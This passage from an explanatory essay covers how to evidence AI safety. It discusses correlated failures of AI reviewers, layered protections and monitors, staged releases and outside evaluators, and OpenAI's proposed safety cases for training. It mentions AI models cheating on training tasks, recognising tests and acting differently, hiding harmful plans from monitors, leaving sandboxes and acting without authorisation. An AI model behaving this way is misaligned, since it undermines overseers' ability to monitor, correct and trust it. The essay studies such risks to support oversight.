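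A developer can reduce the overlap by testing many reviewers on the same set of known bad actions and choosing the pair with the fewest shared misses, which may not be the two best individual reviewers. The developer can also use reviewers from different companies, although the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this helps less with the strongest models. Another option is to give the reviewers different information, showing one only the agent's actions and the other its reasoning as well.

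A check that does not use an AI model is probably better still. A short program that blocks any invoice without a matching order would stop many fraudulent invoices, however convincing the accompanying email. Its gaps, such as invoices that match a fraudulent order, are unrelated to what AI models find difficult. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend safety monitors that are simple and as separate as possible from the main control system.

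OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including the model's own training, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) and monitors. If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. These layers are more varied than a panel of similar models, but some can still fail together. The monitors work best when a model's written reasoning includes its plans. If training produced a model that was disposed to cause harm but whose reasoning didn't show it, the training layer would have failed and the monitors would also be less effective.

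### What outside evaluators and real use add

Other industries also rely on imperfect records. A drug trial with 3,000 patients cannot rule out a fatal side effect that strikes one patient in 2,000, so doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over years of use. Their example is the Bell telephone exchanges in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

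Safety engineers also accept that some levels of reliability are too high to measure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Guidelines for British nuclear plants instead told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and to use separate safety mechanisms if they needed greater reliability. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and running that many tests is realistic for many AI systems too.

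AI developers have started to build this kind of record. OpenAI now divides a model's development into research, use by its own staff and release to the public, and requires a safety review before each new stage. A staged release provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because the tasks are real. If a company gave a new model to a small share of its customers and they used it a million times without serious harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of serious harm for similar customers. Starting with a small group also means that fewer people would be affected if something went wrong.

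Outside evaluators make the record more credible. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without its restrictions, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. However, OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

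Governments are beginning to collect evidence as well. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House has asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the details. The article compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. It also gives the main objection to this comparison, which is that waiting to learn from the first accident would be too dangerous if people could permanently lose control of an AI.

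Track records are much better evidence about frequent harms than about catastrophes that could happen only once. An AI that gives bad medical advice will do so often enough for people to notice, count the cases and correct it. But a clean record doesn't rule out an unacceptable risk of a one-time catastrophe. Developers can count lesser events that might lead to one, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, but then they have to argue that those events are a good guide to the risk of catastrophe.

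### What OpenAI's safety cases would require

Such an argument usually goes in a safety case. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that an AI safety case should ideally set a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as "nascent", while other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

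OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents. OpenAI admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

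The proposal covers technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists many of the measures and notes that they apply only to this stage of training, not to deployment. The second column below gives the kind of evidence each measure would need.

| Measure | What would show that it works |
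|---|---|
| Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the rest | Inspection of the tasks, and evaluations of the trained model |
| Track how often models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress | Evaluations, and a reliable way to detect recognition |
| Have models attack the sandboxes and repair whatever they find | A long search by capable attackers that finds nothing new |
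| Monitor agents live and catch nearly all misaligned actions | The share of known bad actions that the monitor catches |
| Alert a member of staff and pause a run automatically | Drills and past incidents |
| Keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter | Inspection of the storage system |
| Hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders | Inspection of the training software |

The last two measures are design features, which an auditor can check directly. The other five depend at least partly on tests or past experience, so the limits on track records also apply to them. For example, if a monitor catches all 300 bad actions in a test, the rule of three shows only that it probably misses at most 1 in 100 bad actions of that kind. The test doesn't cover new kinds of bad actions.

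The limits on test recognition address a weakness that ordinary safety cases do not have. They would be most useful if developers also reported how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes a situation is real. A low recognition rate is reassuring only if the model could not have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, was unsure whether the measures would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Aircraft software is a precedent for approval without a measured failure rate. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined asked for good engineering practice and documentation, on the grounds that no method of estimating how often the software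 would fail could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this fell far short of demonstrating the reliability aircraft needed, and recommended designing the software's surroundings so that safety never depended on it being that reliable.
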